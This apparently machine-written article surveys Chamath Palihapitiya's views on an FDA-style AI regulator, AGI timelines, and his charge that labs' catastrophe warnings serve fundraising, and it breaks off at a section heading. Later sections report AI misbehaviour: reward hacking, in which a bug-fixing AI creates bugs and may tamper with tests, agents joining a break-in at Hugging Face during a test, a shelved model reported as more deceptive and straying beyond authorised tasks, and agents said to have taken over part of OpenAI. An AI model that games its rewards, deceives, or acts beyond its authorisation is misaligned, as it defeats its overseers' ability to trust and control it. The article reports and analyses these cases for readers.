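# Chamath Palihapitiya on AGI and the existential risk from AI

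## Who Palihapitiya is and why he wanted an AI regulator in 2023

Chamath Palihapitiya is a Silicon Valley investor and one of the four hosts of *All-In*, a podcast about technology, business and politics. He led the growth, platform and mobile teams at Facebook and then founded Social Capital, an investment firm whose investments have included the messaging company Slack and the AI chip designer Groq. He is chief executive of both Social Capital and 8090, an AI company he co-founded, according to *Chamath Palihapitiya*, the All-In Podcast's profile of him. He trained as an electrical engineer and has made his career running and funding companies, not in AI research. Much of what he has said about AI came in arguments with his co-hosts, the investors Jason Calacanis and David Sacks and the entrepreneur David Friedberg.

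Many of those arguments concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across the full range of intellectual work. There is no agreed test for AGI, so people can disagree about whether a particular system qualifies. Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some of the people who warn of this risk work for frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

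Frontier labs usually keep their best models on their own servers and sell access. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it on their own machines. Palihapitiya usually calls such models "open source". The difference matters for regulation because a company can shut off a service, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. It also matters for the worry about regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to protect themselves from competitors. An approval process that costs millions of dollars would be an inconvenience for OpenAI but might put a start-up out of business.

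Palihapitiya now says that warnings of AI catastrophe serve the companies that issue them. In the spring of 2023 he called for a federal AI regulator, and he was the only one of the four hosts who wanted one immediately.

### The proposal

The occasion was a piece of hobbyist software. In April 2023 the hosts devoted much of an episode, All-In Podcast's *AutoGPT's massive potential and risk, AI regulation, Bob Lee/SF update*, to AutoGPT, then about two weeks old. An ordinary chatbot answers one prompt and waits for the next. AutoGPT let the model prompt itself: it broke an assignment into a list of tasks, worked through them and added new ones as it went. A friend of Sacks had used it to plan a family trip to a winery. Palihapitiya was struck by the pace. Breakthroughs that used to take years were now arriving in days or weeks, he said, and this was the moment for "a real conversation about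 regulation". (He was not predicting that machines would soon do everything; in the same episode he gave human judgment decades.)

He had already made the case in a tweet, which Calacanis read out. New drugs need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), new kinds of aircraft from the aviation regulator, and new securities from the securities regulator. AI would need a similar body, and the FDA's process seemed to him the best template.

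Palihapitiya admired the FDA's flexibility. The president appoints its commissioner, but the agency works at arm's length from politics and hires specialists. It also has many routes to approval, including separate ones for breakthrough treatments and medical devices. Some, such as emergency use, take days, while others take months or years. He wanted a similar new organisation for AI and warned against giving the job to an existing agency.

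The scheme would not restrict research. Developers could write what they liked, and review would begin when they wanted to release it. Palihapitiya compared this to drug regulation, under which a chemist may make any compound in the laboratory but has to run trials and submit the results to experts before selling it as a drug. Reviewers would run the model or agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and watch how it behaved before allowing its release. Palihapitiya had used a similar process when he ran Facebook's platform. His team ran outside developers' code in a sandbox, worked out what it was for and told them whether it could go live. Apple and Google do much the same for phone apps. For AI, he expected the government to give this duty to the companies that supply the computing power, with the new body's experts designing the tests.

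His first reason was that AI would be regulated one way or another. "There is no world in which this will be unregulated," he told the others, so the choice was between a purpose-built body and something worse. His example was Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Congress had been unable to replace it, which left the Supreme Court to apply an old statute to social media. He predicted that AI would likewise end up under a brittle law or under agencies stretching old legislation to fit, and that judges would then decide a question he thought they were the last people who should decide.

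The second reason was misuse. Somebody had released a version of AutoGPT called ChaosGPT, with instructions to destroy humanity. Sacks called it a joke, and one of the hosts pointed out that its checklist included staying within the law. Palihapitiya thought this missed the point, which was that an agent could remove the need for technical skill in hacking. Anyone who wanted to bring down a plane could then tell an agent about an unpatched flaw in Windows and ask it to break into the aircraft's systems.

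He also briefly raised risks beyond misuse. Pressed on the burden for small developers, he granted that review would cause some friction, but said the worst outcomes, "the AGI type outcomes", were so bad that "they're worth slowing some folks down". He did not say what those outcomes were, and his examples were all of people misusing agents, never of a system escaping its makers' control. Still, he was willing to slow innovation to avoid a catastrophe that had not happened. Safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems under control and doing what their makers intend, make the same basic argument.

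Later that month he made a more businesslike case in an opinion piece for The Information, *The Case for Big Action to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that people in technology are wary of regulation, but that open, accountable and expert oversight has historically helped economies scale, even when it came late or worked badly at first. He called regulation a "proven boundary condition of capitalism". By this argument, a regulator benefits the industry as well as the public.

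### The objections

Friedberg thought the plan wouldn't work because people can write and run software anywhere. He said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, took up only a few terabytes by some estimates, so anyone with a copy on a hard drive could run it on servers in any country. If the United States held its developers back, he argued, other countries would take the lead and attract the talent. He preferred to ban harmful acts, such as breaking into computers, rather than regulate the tools, noting that Microsoft Word needs no government approval even though people can forge letters with it.

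Palihapitiya answered that an agent has to connect to the internet to do any damage, and that somebody hosts it when it does, so the checks should happen at the host. People who wanted to run a model locally could do as they pleased. One of the others objected that a malicious user would avoid Amazon's cloud and set up private servers, perhaps abroad. Palihapitiya replied that America would learn to block traffic from countries whose oversight it did not trust. Friedberg said that enforcing this would require monitoring and firewalls across the open internet.

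This exchange exposed the weakest part of the proposal. A checkpoint at the big cloud companies would catch careless firms and casual vandals but miss a determined attacker with a downloaded model, the kind of person Palihapitiya had been describing. Still, the two men disagreed less than it seemed. Friedberg had conceded at the outset that rules on commercial release were feasible, and Palihapitiya wanted the review to happen at release. The plan also didn't need a world government, which Friedberg thought was hopeless. Palihapitiya expected separate national bodies with overlapping standards, as there are for medicines in Europe, Canada and Japan.

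Sacks expected AI to become as powerful as Palihapitiya feared, but thought it was too early to regulate because nobody knew what to test for. Drug regulators have the double-blind trial, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real treatment, but AI had no equivalent. AutoGPT was harmless when the friend used it for the winery trip and in nearly every other use, so a reviewer would have to guess at the rare user who would turn it to something vile. Sacks also thought an agency would give approvals to big donors and the well connected, whereas Silicon Valley had grown through what he called permissionless innovation, in which a student could start a project in a dorm room without asking anybody.

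Palihapitiya called the idea that nobody could devise a test "laughable". He said drug companies negotiate with the FDA over what to measure and how, rather than taking a standard exam. He bet that if the teams at DeepMind and OpenAI had to agree on whether a model was sound, they would find a systematic way to do it. Drug trials are expensive, he argued, because they involve giving a compound to hundreds or thousands of people of different ages and backgrounds. An AI agent could be tested without patients by running it in a sealed copy of the internet, and he said it would "probably" take weeks to find out whether the agent was good or bad.

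Palihapitiya had the stronger argument about cost, but Sacks had found a real gap in the test. A reviewer can watch a phone app do the fairly fixed set of things it does. A general-purpose model does whatever its next user asks, so two weeks without incident in a sandbox is weak evidence of what it would do for a user who wants to crash a plane. Palihapitiya was counting on experts to solve this problem but did not say how they would.

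Specialists later disagreed on the same question. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, examined the FDA model, in which the government requires experiments and bases its licensing decision on the results. He concluded that, "simplistically applied", it would suit the risks of frontier AI poorly. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, drew on the FDA's history to argue for an AI counterpart in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who suggested requiring a government licence to deploy frontier models widely and perhaps to develop them at all. They cited aviation, drug manufacturing and banking as precedents, a list much like the one in Palihapitiya's tweet. In 2023, he therefore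 agreed on this question with people whose warnings he now treats with suspicion.

Calacanis took a middle position. He had given alarming examples of his own, including agents that mass-produce fake banking sites, but he wanted the industry to regulate itself first, as Hollywood had done with film ratings, so that the government would not have to step in.

### What became of it

Palihapitiya kept arguing for a regulator for a few weeks. The Information ran his essay on 25 April 2023 and, two days later, a rival one by the entrepreneur Roddy Lindsay, who argued that the federal government moves too slowly to keep up with AI. The Information also held a subscriber call with both men about the need for regulation. On 9 May Palihapitiya republished his essay on Social Capital's research site.

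On 16 May, Sam Altman, chief executive of the frontier lab OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for something similar (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He wanted "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Wheeler 2023). According to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, he also proposed independent audits and specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He wanted the licences to cover systems on the way to AGI, not the models available at the time.

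Altman's proposal answered some of Sacks's objections from April. It named at least one thing to test for, and its threshold would exempt the student in the dorm room. It did not address the suspicion about motives, since Altman ran the company best placed to get a licence. The hosts discussed the testimony on 19 May, in a segment that the show notes of All-In Podcast (2023) describe as Altman "playing chess with regulators". Sacks said that Altman had gone straight for regulatory capture. Palihapitiya still favoured "thoughtful oversight", according to All-In Podcast Summary's *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators, AI's "nuclear" potential, big pharma bundling* (2023), though the phrase comes from the unsigned summary and may not be his. He also said that, for the first time in modern history, Silicon Valley was warier of a technology than Wall Street was. He had therefore heard the capture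 argument from a friend, at some length, by May 2023, and it does not seem to have changed his mind then.

The question of an AI regulator came up again in August 2026, when Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were backing one modeled on FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds and runs FINRA under the supervision of a government agency. According to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), Sacks criticized this idea, saying that a body that tests AI models before release would be an FDA or an aviation regulator under another name. Palihapitiya had offered both agencies as templates for an AI regulator three years earlier. The hosts also discussed an industry-run alternative based on the film industry's, according to Summify's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter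 Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), which is roughly the position Calacanis had held in 2023.

Palihapitiya spoke about openness. He said outsiders can follow an open model's "thinking tokens", the intermediate text it produces on the way to an answer, and check its behaviour for themselves, whereas with a closed model they have to trust the company's account. Shortform reports no view from him on the FINRA proposal itself, and it would be a mistake to attribute Sacks's view to him.

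The evidence is too thin to call this a reversal, because somebody could want outsiders to inspect models and an agency to approve them too. But Palihapitiya has shifted from relying for safety on experts who could block a system before release, as he did in 2023, to relying in August 2026 on anybody who chooses to inspect it. With open models, most of that inspection happens after release, when nobody can withdraw the model. Open models could also have avoided review under his 2023 plan, which let people run whatever they liked on their own machines.

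Palihapitiya does not appear to have explained in public how his 2023 proposal fits with what he says now, or to have withdrawn it.

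## What he has said about whether and when AGI will arrive

Palihapitiya does not appear to have put a date on AGI. In April 2023 he thought AI agents were decades away from replacing good human judgment, and in October 2026 he reportedly said AGI had already arrived in some form. In between, he talked mostly about money, particularly whether AI would earn back what companies were spending on it.

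At different times, Palihapitiya has made versions of three claims that could all be called scepticism about "AGI hype": that the capability is far off, that it exists but can't yet reach many users, and that the companies built on it are overpriced. Someone could believe any one of these and reject the other two.

### Judgment and code in 2023

Palihapitiya made the "decades" remark in All-In's *E124*, the same episode in which he argued for a regulator. Calacanis had described AI first helping people with their work, then automating it and finally making the job obsolete, and asked where Palihapitiya stood. "I think it's going to take decades for agents to replace good judgment," he answered, and he said judgment was where people had "some defensible ground".

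He did not think programmers were in that position. He said excellent engineers used to be worth far more than average ones because they made better decisions, but AI tools now gave everyone those decisions. He compared this to chess, where software can find the best move in any position, so knowing it no longer sets a player apart. Companies had once paid people to choose the right database or cloud provider, but he said an agent would find the cheapest option and switch whenever a cheaper one came along. It would be "ruthless", in his word, because a salesman could not influence it with a steak dinner.

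He therefore expected an upheaval in software almost at once. He thought investors should fund hundreds of one-person teams to rebuild the products of large software companies using agents, and that the teams would succeed in less than a year. He expected venture capital to shrink too. One of his funds had been $1 billion, and he now thought the right sum for the next four years might be $50 million. Mollman (2023) reports in *Chamath Palihapitiya says there’s a ‘reasonable case to make’* that by November he saw a "reasonable case" that the job of venture capitalist "doesn't exist" in a world of two-person start-ups.

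The one-year forecast failed. *E124* (2025), a page on a website that grades the hosts' predictions, lists it as wrong because AutoGPT kept getting stuck in loops and there was no documented case of a lone developer rebuilding a major business product by April 2024. He was right about the direction, though. In May 2026, Palihapitiya introduced an essay on AI agents by saying that AI was generating 75% of Google's new code.

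### Spending, revenue and "autocomplete"

On the podcast at the end of May 2024, he said that the big technology companies were spending $26 billion a quarter on AI and could not keep doing so without a return. If the revenue did not come, he argued, the chipmaker Nvidia was worth less than the market thought, and investors would punish its customers as well. A few weeks later, Sequoia Capital's essay *AI's $600B Question* raised the same worry, that the building boom implied far more revenue than AI businesses were earning.

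This was a conditional forecast about share prices, and the punishment he predicted did not follow. By November 2025 the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were growing quickly, and Nvidia's shares had risen by more than half since he spoke. The argument also had no bearing on how soon AGI would arrive, because a company can overpay for chips that work well.

He addressed capability more directly in Social Capital's annual letter of April 2026, where he wrote, "Superintelligence is coming but it's not here yet". Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond human ability, a higher bar than AGI. He called today's AI "an ultra-advanced, mathematically grounded autocomplete and logic checker".

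"Autocomplete" describes how a language model produces its output, by predicting what comes next, but it doesn't establish a limit on what AI can do. A system that correctly predicts every line of a new proof has still proved the theorem. Palihapitiya seems to accept this. In the same passage, he conceded that the tasks a model could reliably complete had grown from ten seconds long in 2022 to many hours in 2025. He also conceded that AI was solving problems that had stumped people for decades, that it matched or beat experts at some work, such as writing code, and that how it did so was still partly a mystery. He objected to the language that AI companies use when they raise money, and wrote that AI did not need to be superintelligent to be "transformational".

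He also argued in the letter that AI models are becoming a commodity, like electricity, so the advantage lies in what people build on top of them. A month later, in All-In's *Pope vs AI, Anthropic's Digital God, AI Job Loss Narrative Flips* (2026), he said, "There is no single best model anymore," and added that the top three models on the leaderboard, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, looked almost indistinguishable.

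The remark gives reason to doubt that any one lab deserves its valuation. But rival models can be level with one another while all of them improve quickly, so it doesn't show that progress had stalled or that AGI is distant.

### The Moonshots interview

On 20 October 2026, Palihapitiya recorded an interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis for an episode of the podcast *Moonshots*, released the next day. Alex (2026) describes the interview in *Chamath Says AGI Is Here*, an article for the local outlet Creative Loafing Charlotte. Alex writes that Palihapitiya believes AGI "has already arrived in some form", but elsewhere puts the claim more cautiously, writing that AI systems "may already be approaching" AGI or may have reached it. Both are paraphrases, so the exact wording may not be Palihapitiya's.

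His argument around the claim is clearer. He said powerful capabilities may exist in research settings without the infrastructure to serve them to millions of customers. That would take data centres, power stations, cooling, chips and many engineers and technicians. A power project takes far longer than a software update because it needs permits, financing and lengthy construction. He predicted a severe shortage of computing capacity over the next several years.

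This has some independent support. Alex cites the International Energy Agency, which projected in 2025 that data centres' electricity use could more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours. The timing is less certain, and Palihapitiya has a financial interest in it because he has been assembling power projects. *All-In's Liquidity '26*, his own firm Social Capital's notes from a conference earlier in 2026, instead records an expectation, in a passage on OpenAI's finances, that computing capacity would be tightest in 2030 to 2032, "not now".

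Near the end of the interview he said he was less invested than at any time in roughly 15 years and could not say with confidence where investors should put their money. This is not the contradiction Alex calls it, as an example from the annual letter shows. Global Crossing and WorldCom spent billions on fibre-optic cable in the 1990s because they believed in the internet. They were right about the internet, but both went bankrupt, and the profits went to the platforms that had the users. In October Palihapitiya was saying that he didn't know which investments would be worth the money, which is a milder claim than saying AI companies are overpriced.

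### What "in some form" could mean

His belief that AGI exists is much harder to reconcile with the forecast he made in 2023. A system that matches people across the full range of intellectual work would have to match their judgment, which he had said was decades away. So either he has given up the forecast or he now means something less by AGI. The words "in some form" suggest the weaker meaning, but he does not seem to have defined the term.

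Some definitions of AGI are looser. Willison (2026) wrote on his blog in January that AGI is here because "generality has been achieved". Earlier systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, each had one purpose, whereas language models are useful for almost anything. This definition requires a system to be general but sets no standard for how good it must be, so it is easy to satisfy. On *All-In* in March 2024, one speaker suggested defining AGI as software equivalent to a human knowledge worker, and another said it had to be smarter than the smartest person who ever lived. AGI might be close or already here by the first standard, while the second is nearer to what most people call superintelligence.

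Two founders of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, think AGI is still to come. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expected it within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is to train a model only on human knowledge as of 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Legg sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. The news site Digg reported that on 25 November he gave it a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

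Palihapitiya's October position is therefore more bullish on its face than Hassabis's or Legg's, which is odd for a supposed sceptic. The difference means little, though, because a claim that AGI exists in some unspecified form, in laboratories that outsiders mostly cannot inspect, is almost impossible to check. Hassabis and Legg said what they were forecasting, so events can prove them wrong.

### Has judgment held out?

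"Decades" means the 2040s at the earliest, so nobody can yet say whether the 2023 forecast is right. New evidence can still make it more or less likely.

Until late 2025 the forecast looked sound. *E124* cites a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, two organisations that test AI models. The benchmark gave agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as software and design, and the best agent automated at most about 2.5% of the work by value. *E124* also cites OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who thought agents might take around a decade to work as people hoped.

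Progress in 2026 was much faster than that. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He also reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

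Mathematics changed just as abruptly. In a December analysis on the forum LessWrong, the user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

Palihapitiya could reply that none of this is judgment. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, and a player in ARC-AGI-3 soon finds out whether a move worked. Developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems like these because each attempt gets a quick and reliable score. Decisions about which company to back or whether to trust a business partner get no such score, and the feedback can be too slow to give a model much practice. Palihapitiya's investment in the chip company Groq paid off in 2025, ten years after he decided to make it, and he wrote in his annual letter that it might take another ten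 to learn whether his 2025 decisions were right.

The difference is real, and it may well slow AI down in some kinds of work. But people learn from the same slow feedback, so it is hard to show that their judgment in these matters is good. The definition of judgment also keeps changing. Choosing a database counted as judgment until, by Palihapitiya's own account in 2023, an agent could do it, and then it became a solved problem. If "judgment" means whatever machines can't do yet, the forecast can never be proved wrong. To make it testable, he would have to name some decisions now, such as picking start-ups, and say how to tell when an agent makes them better than a good investor.

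### Harm before deployment

The shortage of power and data centres is reassuring if the danger from AI depends on how many people use it. AI can't replace millions of office workers, for example, until there are enough chips to do their work. Safety researchers also worry that a system can do harm inside the laboratory that built it, before any customer has it.

Before a lab launches a new model, its staff test it, often by giving it tools and difficult assignments, and use it in their own research. The model may then have access to the company's computers, including the code that trains and monitors other models. If it pursues a goal that nobody intended, it could tamper with its own tests or break into outside systems. None of this requires a bigger electricity grid, because running a thousand copies of a model in-house takes far less computing than serving the 900 million people who, according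 to Social Capital's conference notes, use ChatGPT each week.

It has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, according to the evaluation group METR, about 700 OpenAI agents joined in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The episode also supports Palihapitiya's 2023 forecast, since the agents were skilled enough to break in but lacked the judgment not to. A shortage of computing power would limit how many copies a lab could run and how quickly trouble could spread, but the lab could still run some, and it might well reserve its best model for its own researchers if it were short of chips.

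Palihapitiya closely follows AI's ability to do research, including research on AI itself. In September he titled one of his weekly newsletters "A Step Toward AI That Improves Itself", and an issue listed in Social Capital Research's *What I Read This Week* for 23 November is titled "AI is doing more of its own R&D". On 6 December he reported in *Anthropic's AI Finds a Theoretical Weakness in Post-Quantum Encryption* (Palihapitiya, 2026) that unreleased Claude models had found a faster way to solve some of the mathematical problems behind new encryption standards. The method helps only when the problems are extremely large, and it does not break the standards at the key sizes now in use. If it had, Anthropic would have had a way to read other people's secrets before selling anyone access to the models that found it. Palihapitiya discussed what the result meant for Bitcoin's security.

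## His charge that warnings of catastrophe serve the AI companies

Since May 2025, Palihapitiya has argued on his podcast and on X that AI companies have commercial reasons to frighten people. He cited fundraising in 2025, rules that would favour the big cloud companies in June 2026, and a campaign against open-weight models by the end of that summer.

### What he has said

Palihapitiya made the charge in late May 2025, in the All-In episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just told Axios that AI could push unemployment to 10% to 20%, and Calacanis wanted to discuss which jobs would be lost. Palihapitiya said he would ignore the question, and that safety warnings "tend to be pretty coincidental with key fundraising moments in Anthropic's journey".

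Meta and Google can pay for AI indefinitely out of their other businesses, he said, but OpenAI and Anthropic can't, so they have to find "an angle". He seemed half admiring. When Calacanis suggested that people were doing this for nefarious reasons, Palihapitiya called it smart, and he agreed that Anthropic's model Claude was a great product. He also thought the money helped spread the belief. Employees who held it were getting rich by selling some of their shares in funding rounds, and he expected them to push it harder as a result.

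Then he asked, "should you fear government overregulation or should you fear autocomplete?" He thought people should not be so afraid of the autocomplete "right now", meaning the models of 2025, though he allowed that it "may get so good that it's an AGI".

A year later, the labs were more optimistic about jobs. On All-In on 29 May 2026, he said the "AI doom and gloom" was a lie that was coming undone, and that the labs were promising a bonanza of jobs now that they needed trillion-dollar stock market listings. According to a summary of the episode, he and the guest, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, described Anthropic's safety message as a deliberate strategy that attracts capital, makes competitors look reckless and gives the company influence over regulators who understand the technology less well.

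In June he sounded angrier, accusing the leaders of the frontier labs of "a consistent pattern of evasiveness and immaturity", according to Asianet Newsable. He thought AI could do a lot to increase economic mobility, and that constant talk of existential risk was slowing its adoption.

On 30 August Palihapitiya called an article by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel "extremely meticulous" and predicted that people would use it to "shut down open source", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns an OpenAI safety story will be used to shut* (2026). Patel had written that OpenAI's agents formed three "secret AI civilizations" in three months, and that the last of these took over part of OpenAI itself. Palihapitiya expected people to argue that if the labs can't control their closed models, things will be far worse when anyone can run an open-weight one.

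Two weeks later he quoted a sentence in which Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Palihapitiya took this to mean that Amodei wanted to "stop open source" and concentrate enormous power with Anthropic, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026).

Amodei does not mention open models in the sentence Palihapitiya quoted. Taken literally, the slowdown he describes would also apply to Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models. Whether it would favour Anthropic depends on which developers it covers. If it limited only the best models, Anthropic would lose its lead and open-weight developers could catch up. If it applied to everyone, and the government enforced it by deciding who may train or publish a model, it would preserve the current ranking, with Anthropic near the top. Palihapitiya's reading fits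 the second policy, but the quotation doesn't show that Amodei was proposing it.

### How fear could concentrate power

Palihapitiya does not seem to have set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from these remarks, it goes like this:

1. Warnings of catastrophe frighten the public and politicians into regulating AI.
2. Regulation costs small companies more, relative to their size, than large ones.
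3. Open-weight models fare worst, because nobody can monitor or recall them.
4. Control of AI therefore ends up with a few large companies.

The labs have a lot to protect. Asianet Newsable reported in June 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public, and that Nasdaq Private Market valued Anthropic at $1.02 trillion and OpenAI at $818.5 billion. The heads of both companies also backed the FINRA-style oversight body, which could leave start-ups subject to rules written by their largest competitors.

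His argument is strongest on open weights. In June he predicted that mistrust of AI would lead governments to require identity checks, monitoring and audit trails. When someone runs a downloaded model, no company is in a position to carry these out, so a law that demanded them for every capable model would amount to a ban on open weights, even if the word "ban" never appeared in it. Palihapitiya seriously fears where this leads. According to the summary of the May All-In episode, he warned of a future in which a single algorithm dictates people's pay and the support they receive.

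The claim about small firms is weaker because legislators can exempt them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI that Anthropic endorsed, imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture that October, Amodei replied publicly that the company had supported the exemption to protect start-ups. An exemption for small developers doesn't necessarily help open-weight models, though, since large companies release some of the best ones.

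Events in June 2026 support the first step of the argument but not the idea that Anthropic benefits. Anthropic had said that its Mythos model might be able to break widely used internet encryption. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed offline until 1 July (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). Talk of danger may well have helped to bring the government in, but Anthropic lost its best products for almost three weeks while it was preparing to go public.

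That month, Palihapitiya himself said the mistrust would help Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have the infrastructure and compliance staff to meet strict requirements. He did not name the labs as winners. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, so the labs' backers might gain. Still, if doom talk slows adoption, as he complained in June, it costs the labs revenue, so it is hard to see how it serves them.

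### Whether money explains the warnings

Anthropic announced funding rounds in March and September 2025, and Amodei's Axios interview fell about halfway between them. But when a company raises money this often, any warning it issues will fall near a funding round. To support his claim about timing, Palihapitiya would have to compare how often Anthropic issued warnings in months when it was raising money and in months when it wasn't. He didn't make that comparison, and instead suggested that listeners ask a language model.

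Using fundraising to explain both the gloom of 2025 and the optimism of 2026 also makes the theory impossible to test by looking at what the labs say. Perhaps private investors like to hear that a technology is frighteningly powerful, while stock market investors and politicians would rather hear about jobs, but then either message would fit the theory.

In May 2025 Palihapitiya asked whether Anthropic's people believed in the danger only when they were raising money. Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser and a critic of the company, answered, "I think they believe it all the time", adding that perhaps they timed the press releases. Sacks put the risk of a superintelligence beyond human control above zero and said he thought about it all the time, but he considered a Chinese victory in AI more likely. A year later Gurley offered a similar alternative to the capture theory, that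 Anthropic's people sincerely think they are "midwifing a deity", and said he didn't know which possibility scared him more.

Sacks and Gurley were talking to Palihapitiya. The other replies below are to the argument in general and don't seem to be addressed to him.

Amodei's record supports Sacks. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues described several ways AI systems could cause harm that their designers did not intend. Amodei was then working at Google, five years before Anthropic was founded. He may still use a sincere belief to raise money, as many founders do.

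Another reply is that if fear sold AI, the biggest sellers would be spreading it. In a 2025 essay, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that most Big Tech chiefs play down the risk. According to the All-In summary, Amazon, Google and Meta also lobbied the Vatican to soften the Pope's 2026 encyclical on AI, which called for regulation. This is a good reply to people who say the whole industry exaggerates the danger, but a weaker one to Palihapitiya, who had said that Meta and Google were too rich to need a ploy.

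His charge is harder to apply to people who warn without needing the money. In May 2023 Demis Hassabis, whose lab belongs to Google, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. So did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to talk freely about the dangers. Like Hinton, Palihapitiya had no frontier model to sell when he warned about AI agents that spring.

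Sacks's response, in the May 2025 episode, was that many of the groups warning about AI share a funder, Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz bankrolled. Holden Karnofsky, who helped set it up, is married to Amodei's sister, who co-founded Anthropic. These ties are a good reason not to count a dozen groups with one funder as a dozen independent sources, but they don't show whether the groups are right.

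The same goes for motive in general. If Anthropic would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, its warnings would be no evidence either way, and we should ignore them and judge the danger by the rest of the evidence. Anthropic's motive would give us no reason to conclude that the danger is small.

Some of that evidence is awkward for the labs. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cited a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor in November, but such a report is unlikely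 to help the company sell its products.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. METR, which sells no AI models, reviewed that claim in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The outside reviewer thought the lab was too confident that its models were safe, whereas under Palihapitiya's theory we would expect the lab to exaggerate the danger and outsiders to correct it downwards.

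If motive counts against Amodei, it also counts against Palihapitiya. His company 8090 builds software with AI and benefits when models are cheap and interchangeable, and open-weight models help make them so. He has also invested in AI chips and in power projects, whose value depends on AI continuing to grow. Strict regulation would hurt much of what he owns, so his warnings about regulation serve his financial interests about as much as Amodei's warnings about AI serve Anthropic's, though Palihapitiya may still be right.

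### The bug-fixing machine

Palihapitiya has repeated at least one of these warnings himself. In May 2026 he appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast and, according to Shortform's *#2494* (2026), described an AI that was assigned to fix software bugs and began creating them so that it could collect the reward for fixing them. Safety researchers call this reward hacking, which means that an AI system earns its training reward in a way its designers did not intend.

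It comes from the way developers train these systems. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The program can only measure a stand-in for what the developers want, which in this case means rewarding bug fixes when the goal is software without bugs.

Suppose the software starts with 10 bugs and each fix earns one point. An honest model can earn at most 10 points. A model that adds 90 trivial bugs and then fixes all 100 earns 100 points, and the software ends up in the same state. The model can learn to do this without malice, because if it tries the trick once by chance, the high score makes it more likely to do it again.

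The obvious repair is to subtract a point for every bug the model adds, which brings the cheat's score back to 10. But the scoring program then has to detect bugs, which it usually does by running a set of tests and counting the failures. The model can earn points by writing code that passes those tests and does nothing else useful, or by tampering with the tests if it has access to them. Each repair closes one loophole but may leave another, and a more capable model is better at finding any that remain. According to Shortform, Palihapitiya made this last point to Rogan and warned that such systems could get around the restrictions people put on them.

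The summary does not identify the lab or the experiment, so the bug story is hard to check. The idea is old, though. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author was Amodei, gives nearly the same example of a cleaning robot that makes messes so that it can earn rewards for cleaning them up.

The interview also included a more dramatic claim, that people may have only hundreds of days left to solve such problems. *Joe Rogan Experience #2494*, on summaries.pages.dev, gives a range of roughly 400 to 700 days. Neither summary identifies the speaker, who may have been Rogan, so they don't support quoting the claim as Palihapitiya's forecast.

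### The break-in of July 2026

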